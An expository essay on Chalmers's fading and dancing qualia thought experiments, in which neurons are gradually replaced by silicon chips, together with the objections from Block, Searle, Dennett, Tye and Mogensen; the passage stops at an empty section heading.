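# Fading and Dancing Qualia: Would Experience Survive the Gradual Replacement of Neurons?

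## Background: functional organization and conscious experience

The fading qualia and dancing qualia arguments are two thought experiments in the philosophy of mind. Both concern a conscious person whose neurons a surgeon replaces, one at a time, with artificial parts. Each part does the job of the neuron it displaces: it picks up the same signals and passes on the same signals at the same moments. The rest of the brain therefore receives exactly what it would have received anyway, and the person goes on talking, walking and complaining of headaches as before. By the end no neurons are left. Does that person still feel anything? The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued that the person does, and that their experience has the same character it always had. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience: what red looks like to someone, or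 how a toothache feels.)

The answer affects how people ought to treat brain emulations, which are computer processes that reproduce the workings of a brain. If an emulation can suffer, people have obligations to it that they may not have to one that feels nothing.

Chalmers starts from the widely shared assumption that experience depends in some lawful way on the physical world, and asks which physical properties matter. Some people have proposed the brain's biochemistry, others its quantum mechanics. Chalmers proposes the brain's functional organization, the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, regardless of what those parts are made of.

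### Functional organization

Chalmers defines a functional organization solely by a number of components, a set of possible states for each component, and a set of dependency rules. The rules specify how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on outside inputs, and how the outputs depend on the components' previous states.

A toy case helps. Take three parts, A, B and C, each of which is either on or off, plus a button for input and a bell for output. Time moves in ticks, and these are the rules:

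| Part | Condition at this tick for being on at the next |
|---|---|
| A | Someone is holding down the button |
| B | A is on and C is off |
| C | B is on |
| Bell | C is on |

If everything is off and someone holds the button down, A comes on, then B, then C. C then shuts B off, which shuts C off a tick later, which lets B come on again. The bell rings for two ticks, stays silent for two, and repeats this until the person lets go of the button.

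An electrician could build this from three relays, closed for on and open for off. A plumber could build it from three water tanks, full for on and empty for off, with floats and valves to enforce the rules. Both devices realize the same organization because their causal dependencies match the rules in the table. A tape recording of the bell does not realize it, even if the rhythm is identical, because the tape keeps ringing after the button is released. The philosopher Ned Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) that a system's organization at a given time includes what it would have done with other inputs or from another state, as well as what it actually does.

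Two systems are functional isomorphs when they share a functional organization and are in corresponding states at the same time. The second condition is needed because a person's sleeping twin might have the same organization but does not have the same experiences. The definition also depends on the grain, which is how finely the system is divided into parts and states. At a very coarse grain, a brain has two parts, the left and right hemispheres. Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine the system's behavioral dispositions, and he uses the level of individual neurons for illustration.

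Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same quality. This is a strong claim because it covers isomorphs made of silicon, water pipes or crowds of people, and because it implies that an isomorph of someone seeing red or having a headache would have the same experience. A weaker principle would imply only that the isomorph has some experience.

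The principle is related to functionalism, the family of theories that classify mental states by their causes and effects. For a functionalist, pain is the state that tissue damage causes and that in turn causes the belief that one is in pain, the wish for relief, and crying out. On this view, pain can occur in systems made of different materials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces much of the early case for functionalism to Hilary Putnam, who pointed out in 1967 that octopuses seem to feel pain although their nervous systems differ greatly from human ones, and that a silicon android might conceivably feel it too.

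### Absent and inverted qualia

Block's paper contains the best-known case against this view. He first imagines a humanlike body whose head is full of little men. A card on a wall inside shows the system's current state, and each man follows one simple rule, such as "if the card shows G and a certain input light comes on, press a certain output button and change the card to M." Together the men carry out a complete table of rules that describes an actual person. In a second version, a billion citizens of China get two-way radios, satellites display the current state where everyone can see it, and the population runs an artificial body by radio for one hour. The body behaves as the person would. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be this system, beyond what it is like to be each citizen.

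If he is right, the system is a case of absent qualia, meaning it has the same functional organization as a conscious being but no experience.

Block's crowd may not be an isomorph in Chalmers's sense, although the usual retelling suggests that it is. The citizens keep track of one overall state, posted on the satellites, whereas a brain has billions of components that each have their own states. This difference also affects how many people are needed. As Sayan recounts in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that an adequate version would need at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 little men. Numbers that large come from assigning one person to each overall state. The number of overall states doubles with each on-off part added, so three parts have eight states and a hundred million parts have about as many as the Churchlands' figure.

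Giving each neuron its own worker would take far fewer people. Chalmers puts the number of neurons in the brain at about a hundred billion, so the crowd would need about that many people, which is more than China has but still imaginable. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* describes a crowd organized at this neuronal level and reports that many people still have a strong intuition that it has no mental states like ours. This is the version that challenges organizational invariance. Block noticed that his original crowd differs from a person in its neurophysiology, and thought this difference might partly explain people's intuitions.

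The other standard worry is that the isomorph has experiences, but not the same ones as the original. It goes back to John Locke, whom Speaks (2006) quotes at length in *Functionalism and qualia*. Locke imagines that a violet looks to one man the way a marigold looks to another, and vice versa. Both men have learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so they sort flowers identically and never disagree about a color. Neither could discover the difference because, as Locke puts it, one man's mind cannot pass into the other's body. Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum. The hypothesis of inverted qualia applies the same idea to functional isomorphs. On this hypothesis, Chalmers's silicon duplicate looks at a ripe apple and has the kind of experience Chalmers has when he looks at the sky. Functional organization would then guarantee that the duplicate has experience, but would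 not determine what that experience is like.

### The stand-off

Chalmers questions the intuition that a billion people communicating by radio could not together produce conscious experience. He argues that a hundred billion neurons seem no more likely to produce it. Nobody who inspected a brain without already knowing about consciousness would guess that it felt anything, yet it does.

Block anticipated this reply. He grants that, intuitively, a "hunk of quivering gray stuff" seems no more likely to have feelings than a group of homunculi. But people know that they have brains and that they have experiences, which gives them overwhelming reason to set aside any doubt about brains. They have no comparable reason to set aside their doubt about the homunculi. Block adds that pain is a good explanation for a person's wince, whereas the wince of a homunculus-driven body is better explained by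 its builders having designed it to copy human wincing.

Those are good reasons for refusing to infer experience from behavior, but much weaker reasons for thinking the crowd has no experience. That claim still rests mainly on the original hunch. Experiments also seem to be of little help, since an isomorph gives the same answer as the original to every question an investigator could ask. Chalmers calls the result a stand-off.

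Chalmers avoids this problem by connecting the exotic system to an ordinary conscious person through a long series of cases, each barely different from the next. Anyone who believes that the exotic system lacks conscious experience must then describe what happens to experience in the cases between. Chalmers thinks that every available description is hard to believe. He says explicitly that this is not a proof, because an opponent can accept the odd consequences. He compares the scenarios to Schrödinger's cat, which refuted no interpretation of quantum mechanics but raised an awkward problem for every one.

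### Natural possibility and nonreductive functionalism

The dispute is about what is possible, and "possible" has at least two relevant senses. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is naturally possible if it could happen under the actual laws of nature. A stone that hovers unsupported in a vacuum near the Earth's surface is logically possible but naturally impossible.

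Chalmers accepts the logical possibility of cases far stranger than Block's. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he describes a zombie twin, identical to him molecule for molecule, in whom "all is dark inside", and says it seems obvious to him that such a creature is logically possible. The twin is a perfect functional isomorph with no experience, but its logical possibility is compatible with the principle of organizational invariance, which Chalmers means as a claim about natural law rather than logic. One can describe masses that do not attract each other without contradiction, even though masses in this universe do attract each other. Chalmers holds that the right organization without experience is also coherent to describe but never occurs in this universe.

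Chalmers calls the position nonreductive functionalism. On this view, a system's functional organization, together with the laws of nature, determines whether it has experience and what that experience is like. But experience is not the same thing as a functional state, and analyzing the system's functions would not reveal that experience exists. The position is compatible with property dualism, which takes experience to be a property that physical systems have in addition to their physical ones, and with some kinds of physicalism.

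Block and Chalmers disagree less than they seem to once these two senses are distinguished. Block argues against the claim that pain is identical to a functional state. If it were, no possible system could have the state without the pain, so a single possible crowd that did would refute the claim. Block says his argument needs only metaphysical possibility (possibility in the broadest sense, whatever the laws of nature are). Chalmers can accept this, but he disputes that an actual population organized in the right way would feel nothing. The usual support for the view that it would feel nothing is weak. *Blindsight, the Absent Qualia Hypothesis, and the Mystery of Consciousness* observes that advocates of absent qualia typically appeal to how easily we can imagine such systems, but ease of imagining is poor evidence about natural law, since people can also imagine a world without relativity.

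### Where the replacement scenario came from

Block's 1978 paper already describes a gradual replacement, though for another purpose. Travelers reach a region of space where tiny people fly ships that imitate electrons, protons and other particles so well that substances built from the ships behave like ordinary carbon and oxygen. The travelers eat and breathe this matter, and after a few years their bodies consist mostly of it. Block thinks they would feel pain just as before, because the electrochemistry of their synapses has not changed. He and Chalmers therefore agree that experience can survive some wholesale replacements. Chalmers's replacement, however, removes the neuron's chemistry, which Block's preserves by replacing only the particles beneath it.

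The thought experiment of replacing neurons with chips came out of an argument about meaning. In 1980 John Searle published the Chinese room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a program's rules. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. One response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists as the brain simulator reply, was that a program might imitate a whole brain neuron by neuron. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The 'causal power' of machines*, challenged Searle's suggestion that understanding needs the brain's particular causal powers. He imagined integrated circuits taking over from a person's brain cells, each with the input-output function of the cell it replaced. On Searle's view, the person would keep talking as before but at some point would stop meaning anything by it.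 Pylyshyn found this astonishing and offered it as a reason to reject the view, but he did not discuss feeling.

Steven Savitt discussed the brain simulator in a short commentary on Searle in the same journal in 1982. Tom Cuda published *Against Neural Chauvinism* in 1985. "Chauvinism" is Block's term for theories that deny minds to things that have them.

The roboticist Hans Moravec hoped the procedure would have a practical use. In the scene he published in *Mind Children* (1988), the patient lies awake while a robot surgeon works through the brain. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* summarizes the steps: the surgeon's fine sensors monitor the exposed cells, a computer builds a simulation that reproduces their activity, and the surgeon removes the cells. In a longer version of the scene, in *Xenology*, the surgeon begins with a clump of about a hundred neurons. Moravec's replacement is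 a program running on a machine beside the patient, whereas Pylyshyn imagined circuits in the neurons' places. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec writes that readers may treat the proposal as a thought experiment, but he regards it as a real and highly desirable way for people to keep up with superintelligent machines, and he calls the metaphysics "a bonus".

Searle returned to the scenario in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Pylyshyn's, arguing that a patient's experience might shrink away while the behavior continues, for all an outside observer can tell. This view is compatible with silicon supporting a mind, and Searle had written in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990) that a thinking machine made of silicon chips might be possible and that nobody yet knew otherwise.

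Both sides agree that the replacement would leave behavior unchanged, since this follows from the setup alone. In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff describes a gadget that replaces a chunk of brain and, by stipulation, affects the rest of the brain just as the chunk did. Speech and movement must then go on as they would have, whatever is inside the gadget. Whether experience would also go on is a further question, which Chalmers made the center of his 1995 paper and of a chapter in his 1996 book, *The Conscious Mind*. He credits Pylyshyn, Savitt, Cuda and Searle with earlier versions of the thought experiment. Chalmers grants, for the sake of argument, that the fully replaced system feels nothing, and then asks what it would be like to be someone halfway through the replacement.

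## The fading qualia argument, step by step

Chalmers calls the isomorph his opponents believe in Robot. It has the same organization as Chalmers but feels nothing. Something other than organization must explain this difference, and he supposes it is the material. Robot has silicon chips where Chalmers has neurons. A long line of intermediate systems connects the two.

### The replacement series

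The system next to Chalmers in the line differs from him only in having a silicon chip in place of one neuron, with connections to the same neighbors. Neurons respond to electrical signals and chemicals, but the chip computes with digital signals, so transducers convert the incoming signals and ions into digital form. The chip then computes the response, and effectors release the right electrical and chemical output. Chalmers adds in *The Conscious Mind* that it makes no difference how the chip computes the response. It might simulate the processes inside the neuron or use a stored table that lists an output for every input.

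In the next system, chips have replaced two neighboring neurons. Converting one chip's digital output into chemicals and back again for the other would be pointless, so a direct connection like the one in Robot replaces the converters between them. The only requirement is that each chip still affects the other as the original neurons would have. The block of chips then grows, one neighbor at a time, and biochemistry remains only in the neurons outside the block and in the converters along its border. When the last neuron has been replaced, the chips exchange only digital signals among themselves, and converters remain only where the system connects to the body's senses and muscles. This last system is essentially a copy of Robot.

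Removing the converters matters because otherwise the series would end with a hundred billion chips still using neurotransmitters to signal to one another. Anyone who thought experience depended on neurotransmitters could then say the crucial ingredient had never been removed. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, contribute to the processing, Chalmers counts them as components too, and chips replace them.

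Because each new chip sends its neighbors the same signals as the old neuron, every system in the line is a functional isomorph of Chalmers. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Andreas Mogensen (2025) points out that Chalmers's principle is only the conditional claim that if isomorphs made of other materials can exist, they have the same experiences as the original. The principle leaves open whether any chip could send the same signals as a neuron.

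Chalmers compares separate systems, all in the same situation at the same moment, and asks whether each is right about what it is feeling then. His argument therefore doesn't require a single patient to live through the whole series of replacements, and none of the systems has to remember how things felt before.

### The argument in six premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Under the actual laws of nature, a functional isomorph of a conscious person could exist without having any experience.
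2. If so, a series of tiny steps, each of which preserves functional organization, leads from a conscious person to that isomorph.
3. Along the series, experience either stops suddenly or fades.
4. It is implausible that experience would stop suddenly.
5. If experience fades, some system in the series is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything it is experiencing.
6. It is implausible that such a system could exist.

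Therefore, it is implausible that an isomorph without experience could exist.

This is a *reductio ad absurdum*. Chalmers adopts his opponents' view as premise 1 to show where it leads. A reductio in mathematics proves the starting assumption false by deriving a contradiction from it. Chalmers's version ends in two outcomes that are strange but not contradictory, so it can only make the assumption look unlikely. In the 1995 paper he concludes that absent qualia are "very unlikely" to be possible, and in the book that they are "almost certainly impossible".

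Someone who accepts that absent qualia would lead either to sudden loss or to a massively mistaken subject cannot consistently consider absent qualia more probable than those two outcomes combined. If they give sudden loss a 2 percent chance of being possible and the mistaken subject 8 percent, they can give absent qualia at most 10 percent. But if they are 60 percent confident that a silicon isomorph would feel nothing, they must give the two outcomes at least 60 percent combined. Logic does not settle which estimates should change, so Chalmers needs independent reasons for thinking that both outcomes are improbable.

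Chalmers spends little time on sudden loss, which would mean that replacing a single neuron could end a whole field of vivid experience. His argument depends mostly on the implausibility of gradual fading, in which the subject would be mistaken about their own experience.

### Joe at the basketball game

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, surrounded by shouting fans and the smell of junk food. The players are wearing vivid red and yellow. Robot is in the same situation and reacts the same way but, by hypothesis, feels nothing. Joe is a system about halfway between the two.

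If experience fades along the series, Joe's must already be much poorer than Chalmers's. Colors must lose their brightness and fine distinctions must drop out before experience disappears. Otherwise a rich experience would vanish all at once, which would be sudden loss again. Chalmers does not claim to know what the fading would be like. Joe's colors might be faint, or they might have darkened almost to black. Chalmers makes them pale and muddy to give a definite example.

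| At the game | What Joe says and judges | What Joe would be feeling |
|---|---|---|
| The uniforms | They are bright red and yellow | Tepid pink and murky brown |
| The shades of red | There are many subtly different ones | Many of them look the same |
| The crowd | It is too loud | A distant rumble |
| The headache | It is throbbing | The mildest twinge |

Joe's brain is built to send the same signals to his mouth as Chalmers's brain does, so Joe says the same things as Chalmers. Showing that he also makes the same judgments takes more argument. If a judgment is a functional state, then Joe has all of Chalmers's judgments and sincerely believes that the uniforms look dazzling. People who reject that account of judgment need another reason to accept that Joe shares Chalmers's judgments, and Chalmers offers one in his reply to Searle.

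Joe may be right that he is having a "red experience" if he uses the phrase to mean the pink kind of experience he has when he looks at red things. Chalmers considers this defense in a note to his book. He is sympathetic to the idea behind it, because he thinks a belief about an experience may be partly made up of the experience itself. But he points out that the defense doesn't work for Joe's judgments about distinctions. Suppose one player wears scarlet and another wears crimson, and both look the same pink to Joe. He will correctly say which is darker, but he will also insist that the two look different to him, which is false however we interpret the word "red".

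Robot makes the same false claims, but Chalmers finds that easier to accept because there is "nobody in there to be wrong". Joe, however, is conscious, reasons as well as Chalmers does, and is paying attention. Chalmers says that in every familiar case, a conscious being who is rational and attentive can generally judge its own experience accurately. He argues that patients who deny their own blindness are not counterexamples, because their reasoning is impaired. If Joe could exist, consciousness and cognition would be far more loosely connected than anyone has reason to think.

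Tom Cuda, who published a replacement argument ten years before Chalmers, went further and held that a description of someone like Joe makes no sense. Chalmers thinks the description is coherent. He says he knows it does not fit him because he directly experiences bright red, although Joe would say the same.

Experience does fade in everyday life, most obviously when people fall asleep. But a sleepy spectator also functions differently. She loses track of the score, answers slowly, and does not believe that she is wide awake and having intense experiences. (If she starts to dream, she may believe it, but then she may well be right.) Similarly, a dog's experience of color is presumably less rich than a person's, but its visual system also distinguishes fewer colors. Joe's visual system distinguishes wavelengths as finely as ever, and only his experience is supposed to have faded. Ordinary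 fading is therefore no precedent for Joe's case, but it is no direct evidence that his case is impossible either, because none of these examples involves a change in the brain's material while its functioning stays the same.

The argument allows the replacement to begin anywhere in the brain. Mogensen considers a series in which chips replace all the neurons that encode visual information before any others. On one view, Joe would then see nothing, but he would still hear the crowd at full volume, feel his headache in full, and go on praising the uniforms. He would closely resemble a patient Searle had already described.

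### Searle's patients

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, asks the reader to imagine going blind because their brain is deteriorating. Doctors try putting silicon chips into the reader's visual cortex, and the reader's sight unexpectedly returns. As the deterioration continues, the doctors implant more chips, until the reader can hear them rattling when they shake their head. Searle describes three ways this could turn out.

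In one version of Searle's thought experiment about replacing a brain with silicon chips, the patient's mental life goes on exactly as before. Searle thinks it "empirically absurd" that silicon alone could duplicate the causal powers of neurons, but he accepts that it is logically possible.

In another of Searle's scenarios, the patient's experience shrinks while his behavior stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask him what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going totally blind, but he hears his own voice, which he can no longer control, report seeing a red object. His experience eventually dwindles to nothing, and no one else can tell. Searle suggests this could happen because consciousness may depend on particular regions of the brain, perhaps the reticular formation (a network of neurons in the brainstem). Those regions might fail while the chips continued to produce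 the right outputs.

In the remaining outcome, the patient's thoughts and feelings stay intact, but he gradually loses the ability to act on them until he is completely paralyzed. He hears the doctors say he is obviously brain dead and they might as well unplug the system, but he cannot tell them they are wrong.

Searle uses these stories to show that consciousness and behavior are logically independent, so that either could exist without the other. Chalmers, who thinks that zombies are logically possible, does not dispute this. But the trapped patient, who hears his own voice report red, also suggests an objection to the fading qualia argument. As his experience fades, he knows that he is going blind, even though his spoken reports are wrong. If Joe were like him, experience could fade without the subject being mistaken about it.

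### No room for new beliefs

Chalmers replies that Joe cannot be like the trapped patient, because nothing in Joe's brain could correspond to the patient's new thoughts. The patient believes that he cannot see, wants to cry out, and is amazed. Joe's remaining neurons cannot be responsible for such thoughts, because each fires exactly when it would have fired in the unaltered brain, where it helped produce thoughts like "Nice basketball game". Searle would not want to say that the chips are thinking them either. The only other possibility is some "magical" interaction between neurons and silicon that changes no signals. Chalmers can just about imagine that a change of material might turn a few experiences from red to blue, but he finds it much harder to believe that it could turn a spectator's contented thoughts into the thought that he is stuck in a bad horror movie.

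The reply is more effective against a trapped Joe than against the patient in Searle's original story. Searle supposes that the chips duplicate the input-output functions of the central nervous system as a whole, so the patient's surviving neurons could be firing abnormally without affecting the chips that operate his mouth. Such a patient could have horrified thoughts, but he would not be a functional isomorph of his former self. In Chalmers's series, each chip copies one neuron's effects on its neighbors, so no surviving neuron ever receives an unusual signal and the abnormal firing cannot begin.

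Chalmers dismisses the paralyzed patient on similar grounds. If the implants stop someone's thoughts from reaching his muscles, they have changed his functional organization, so the principle of organizational invariance does not apply to him. In a review of Chalmers's book, Searle objected by citing real patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can leave people fully conscious but unable to move (Searle, *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, 1997). In a published exchange of letters, he argued that these patients behave just like unconscious people, so on Chalmers's definition the two groups have the same functional organization, although only one is conscious (Chalmers and Searle, *Consciousness and the Philosophers*, 1997). In a further reply, Chalmers answered that the two groups share only their behavior, and that a paralyzed but conscious brain does a great deal that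 an unconscious brain does not. Chalmers is right that these patients are not a counterexample, because his definition covers the states of a system's internal components as well as its outputs.

The difference between behavior and organization also answers the objection that the argument proves too much. Ned Block described a machine that produces humanlike behavior by looking up every response in one huge table. A critic might say that if a series of small steps could show that Robot is conscious, another series could show that Block's machine is too, which would seem implausible. Chalmers replies first that systems that merely behave alike need not make the same judgments, just as an actor playing a man in agony does not judge that he is in agony. The intermediate cases therefore need not include anyone like Joe. Second, no one has described a series of small steps from a brain to a giant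 table that preserves behavior throughout. Chalmers does allow a look-up table inside each chip, but this preserves the pattern of influence among billions of separate parts, which a single table for the whole brain would eliminate.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett found a different gap in the story of the trapped patient. In *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993), he suggests that the voice might belong to a new consciousness that takes over the patient's body as he dwindles, using his name and recalling his memories. Readers tend to miss this possibility because Searle tells them to imagine everything from the patient's point of view. Dennett adds that neither the patient nor the doctors could find out whether it was true. If it were, the chips would support experience, and the fully replaced system would not be a case of absent qualia. But this does not show how a trapped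 patient could exist in Chalmers's series. The dwindling original would still be having horrified thoughts, even though his remaining neurons would still be firing as they do in a contented spectator.

### What Chalmers assumes about belief

Chalmers says that, unless one is a very strong kind of dualist, a difference in belief must appear in some process in the system. This could mean merely that two people cannot differ in their beliefs without differing physically. This modest assumption does not exclude a trapped Joe, who differs physically from Chalmers because half his brain is silicon. To exclude him, Chalmers needs the stronger claim that beliefs cannot differ unless functional organization differs.

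Chalmers argues for the stronger claim on the grounds that the alternative would require an absurdly arbitrary law of nature. Under such a law, a certain organization would produce the thought "Pretty colors!" in neurons but "Alas!" when partly in silicon. Chalmers later complained that Searle had never addressed this point.

Someone who holds a biological theory of consciousness might answer that they already accept a law of this kind for experience, since they think the same organization produces vivid red in neurons and no experience in silicon, and that they could accept one for belief as well. I think the best reply would have to address how much such a law would do.

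A law that produced the trapped patient is much harder to believe than one that links experience to neurons and only has to end experience when the neurons are replaced. It would have to give the patient new thoughts that were specific and true, including the thought that he was going blind, although nothing in his brain's processing had registered any blindness.

Searle's own account of belief leaves him another option. He holds that only systems capable of consciousness have any psychology, and that an unconscious belief counts as a belief only because it could become conscious. On this account, Joe might lose his beliefs about bright colors along with his experiences of them, and acquire no new beliefs. His exclamations about the uniforms would then express no belief, so he would not be mistaken. But he would still be conscious and have dim experiences, and he would be unable to form a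 true judgment about how dim they were. Chalmers claims that ordinary subjects are at least capable of reasonable judgments about their experience, and Joe would still be an exception.

Chalmers thinks experiences may partly make up beliefs about experience, so he cannot just assume that functional organization fixes all such beliefs. As a post on the philosophy blog Vacchablogga explains, that would assume that organization fixes experience, which is what he set out to show. The post proposes a weaker assumption, that organization fixes people's judgments about whether their experience has changed over time. This is enough for the case of a patient who lives through the replacement and reports that everything still looks the same. Joe is considered at a single moment, so in his case Chalmers can rely on the judgment that the scarlet and crimson uniforms look different, which does not seem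 to include any particular color experience as an ingredient.

An opponent can also accept that Joe is possible and massively mistaken. Chalmers considers this unattractive but "not obviously wrong", and in 1996 he thought his other argument, about dancing qualia, was stronger. Mogensen reports that Chalmers now considers the fading qualia argument stronger.

The dispute is over three premises. The duplicate premise is that an artificial part could reproduce a neuron's effects on the rest of the brain closely enough to preserve the relevant functional organization. The noticing premise is that a rational, attentive subject could not be wrong about nearly all of its experience. The gradual change premise is that experience could not disappear over the series of replacements without first fading.

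## The dancing qualia argument, step by step

Even if the fading qualia argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot has some experience. Robot might still see blue where Chalmers sees red. ("Blue" here means the kind of experience Chalmers has when he looks at the sky, whatever word Robot uses for it.)

Repeating the replacement series does not rule this out. If Chalmers sees red at one end and an inverted isomorph sees blue at the other, the systems between them could see something in between. Chalmers allows that these might be colors no human has ever experienced. He finds that odd but not vastly implausible, because none of these systems is mistaken in the way Joe is. A half-inverted spectator who says that the scarlet and crimson uniforms look different to her is right, and her colors are as intense as she says they are. She uses the word "red" for an experience that Chalmers would not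 call red, but so does the fully inverted isomorph, and anyone who takes inverted qualia seriously has already accepted that.

Chalmers also considers two well-known stories about inversion. Neither is a counterexample to organizational invariance, because neither contains two isomorphs whose experiences differ. In the first, a surgeon crosses the connections between a sleeper's retinas and the rest of the brain, and the sleeper wakes to a red sky. As in Locke's story of the violet and the marigold, the behavior of someone born with crossed connections might never reveal the inversion. But the crossed connections change the brain's functional organization, so this person is not an isomorph of anyone with normal wiring. In the second story, devised by Ned Block, kidnappers take a person to a planet where the sky is yellow and the grass is red, and fit lenses that invert colors so that everything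 looks normal. The person's internal organization and experience are both the same as they would have been on Earth.

### Two neighbors who see different colors

The second argument uses only two systems from the same series. Chalmers considers the systems in which chips have replaced 10 percent of the brain, 20 percent, and so on, and claims that at least one pair of neighboring systems must differ significantly in experience.

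Suppose, to use invented numbers, that red and blue lie 50 just-noticeable steps apart, where one step is the smallest difference in color that an attentive person can detect. The series divides into ten stretches, each replacing a tenth of the brain. If every stretch shifted experience by less than 5 steps, the total would be less than 50 and the series would not reach blue. So at least one stretch shifts experience by 5 steps or more.

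When used against inverted qualia, the argument does not need the gradual change premise, because it does not matter how the change is distributed. Experience might stay red for most of the series and then jump to blue at a single neuron, in which case one stretch accounts for all 50 steps. It might also pass through green and yellow on the way, which would only add steps.

The calculation gives a weaker result when the two experiences are close together. If two shades of dark red are only 9 steps apart, each stretch could shift experience by 0.9 of a step, and nobody would notice any of the shifts. Chalmers accepts that experiences can differ by too little to notice. If tiny changes in a shade of paint never altered the viewer's experience, a thousand of them in a row could turn red paint blue without changing the experience, which is absurd.

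Replacing more of the brain at a time would catch smaller inversions. With *D* steps between the two experiences and *n* equal stretches, some stretch must shift experience by at least *D*/*n* steps:

| Distance between the experiences (invented) | Share of the brain per stretch | Smallest possible value of the largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | One tenth | 5 steps |
| 9 steps | One tenth | 0.9 of a step |
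| 9 steps | One quarter | 2.25 steps |
| 9 steps | One half | 4.5 steps |

Chalmers limits the switch to less than half of the brain, because an opponent could reasonably say that exchanging half creates a new person, who would have no reason to notice a difference from somebody else's experience. He thinks 20 or 25 percent might be safe. He adds that color experience is unlikely to depend equally on every part of the brain. If it depends mainly on a small area of the visual cortex, a surgeon can exchange that whole area, and the entire inversion happens at once. Even a small inversion should be visible.

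If color does depend evenly on the whole brain, isomorphs might still differ by a few barely distinguishable shades. Chalmers considers this an arbitrary way for the world to be, because one would expect either all experiences to be invertible or none. He could still accept it, since the differences would be too slight to be interesting.

### The backup circuit and the switch

Chalmers makes himself one of the two neighbors and calls the other Bill. Chalmers sees red, while Bill sees blue, or at least something clearly different from red. The only physical difference between them is that Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has a small region of neurons.

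A surgeon now builds a copy of Bill's circuit and installs it in Chalmers's head as a backup. Both circuits receive the same signals from the rest of the brain, so they stay synchronized, but only one at a time can send signals out. While the neurons are in control, the backup has no effect on anything. Flipping a switch disconnects the neurons' outputs and connects the chips' outputs instead.

At that moment Chalmers becomes more or less the same system as Bill, apart from an idle lump of neurons that the surgeon could destroy. Bill sees blue, so Chalmers's experience of the apple on the desk, which he has been looking at all along, changes from red to blue. If someone keeps flipping the switch back and forth, his experience "dances" between the two colors.

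Chalmers notices nothing. The chips send the same signals the neurons would have sent, so the rest of his brain behaves as if nobody had touched the switch. He does not look startled, lose his train of thought or remark that something strange is happening. Any such reaction would mean that the two circuits differed in function, which the setup rules out. He also cannot privately think that his colors are flipping, for the same reason that Joe could not privately know he was fading.

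If inverted qualia are possible, a rational person can stare at an apple while its apparent color repeatedly and completely changes, without noticing. Chalmers grants that this description contains no contradiction, though only just, and he considers it about as believable as the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago. His principle is that rational people who are paying attention can notice when their experiences change significantly. He defines a significant difference as one that a person having both experiences would notice. But an opponent who accepts dancing qualia would say that Chalmers has both experiences when the switch is flipped and does not notice, so "significantly" has to mean "by as much as people notice in ordinary life".

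Surgeons could in principle carry out the experiment. Chalmers thinks it would be pointless, because everyone knows he would report a constant shade of red. He says the report would leave him even more convinced that organization determines experience, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. But the design of the circuit guarantees this report whether or not his colors are dancing, so the report could not support either view.

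The same switch can be used to argue against absent qualia. Somewhere between Chalmers and an unconscious Robot, two neighboring systems differ significantly in experience, and switching between their circuits would make the experience of the basketball game go from vivid to tepid and back. This version requires a tepid stage. If experience went from vivid to nothing at a single neuron, the switch would alternate between full experience and none. Mogensen notes that people would naturally miss gaps in consciousness, because nobody is "there" to register a gap while it lasts. An opponent who already accepts sudden loss can therefore accept this flicker too, so the argument against absent qualia still needs the premise that experience changes gradually.

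### Attention, speed and history

The switch cannot test every difference between isomorphs. Chalmers concedes one exception, an inversion at the edge of the visual field, where the subject is not attending. He cites 1995 experiments by Rensink, O'Regan and Clark in which viewers missed large changes to a picture if they were not concentrating on the features that changed. But a law that allowed inversion only there would be peculiar, because experience would depend on the brain's material until the subject attended to it, and then on organization alone. A green patch at the edge would presumably flip back to red whenever attention reached it.

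The two circuits must also run at the same speed, since a circuit much faster than neurons could not replace them in a working brain. Chalmers can slow the fast isomorph down before the experiment, but this leaves open whether the change of speed itself alters experience. He thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could invert colors when nothing else could.

A switch also cannot give anyone a different past. Chalmers imagines that someone born in the Southern Hemisphere sees green where a physically identical twin born in the North sees red. The past affects experience by leaving traces in the brain, but the twins have the same traces. A distant birthplace would therefore have to affect present experience directly, which Chalmers sees little reason to believe.

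Michael Tye gives history more weight in "Homunculi Heads and Silicon Chips: The Importance of History to Phenomenology," his chapter in a 2019 volume on Block's work. The Partially Examined Life's *Ep. 223*, a podcast interview with Block, presents it as a variation on the fading qualia argument. Tye accepts that a person would remain conscious while chips replaced their neurons one by one. He says the same of Block's traveler, whose body comes to consist of tiny ships imitating particles. But he denies that Block's crowd, which runs an artificial body by radio, is conscious. He concludes that a difference in history best explains these verdicts, since the patient and the traveler began as ordinary conscious people and the crowd did not. On a view like this, a patient could keep their experience through the whole replacement while an identical but newly built system had none.

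Much depends on whether the crowd has experience. Tye likens it to a large corporation and says there would be nothing wrong with dismantling it after an hour. Block, replying in the same volume, complains that Tye appeals to plausibility at every crucial point, and counts ten uses of the word and its variants. Another difficulty is how closely the crowd matches a person. If it matches only in broad outline, its organization differs from the patient's, and that difference could explain why it lacks experience without appeal to history. If it matches neuron for neuron, its organization is unlike that of any corporation that has ever existed, so Tye's comparison is poor evidence that it feels nothing.

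Chalmers also notes that history can vary in the fading qualia argument, where the systems are separate and need not share a past. One could imagine a row of systems that are physically alike today, but each contains fewer parts from the original patient and more from the factory than the one before. If the first is conscious and the last is not, Tye has to say what it is like to be the ones in the middle.

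### A change of experience and an experience of change

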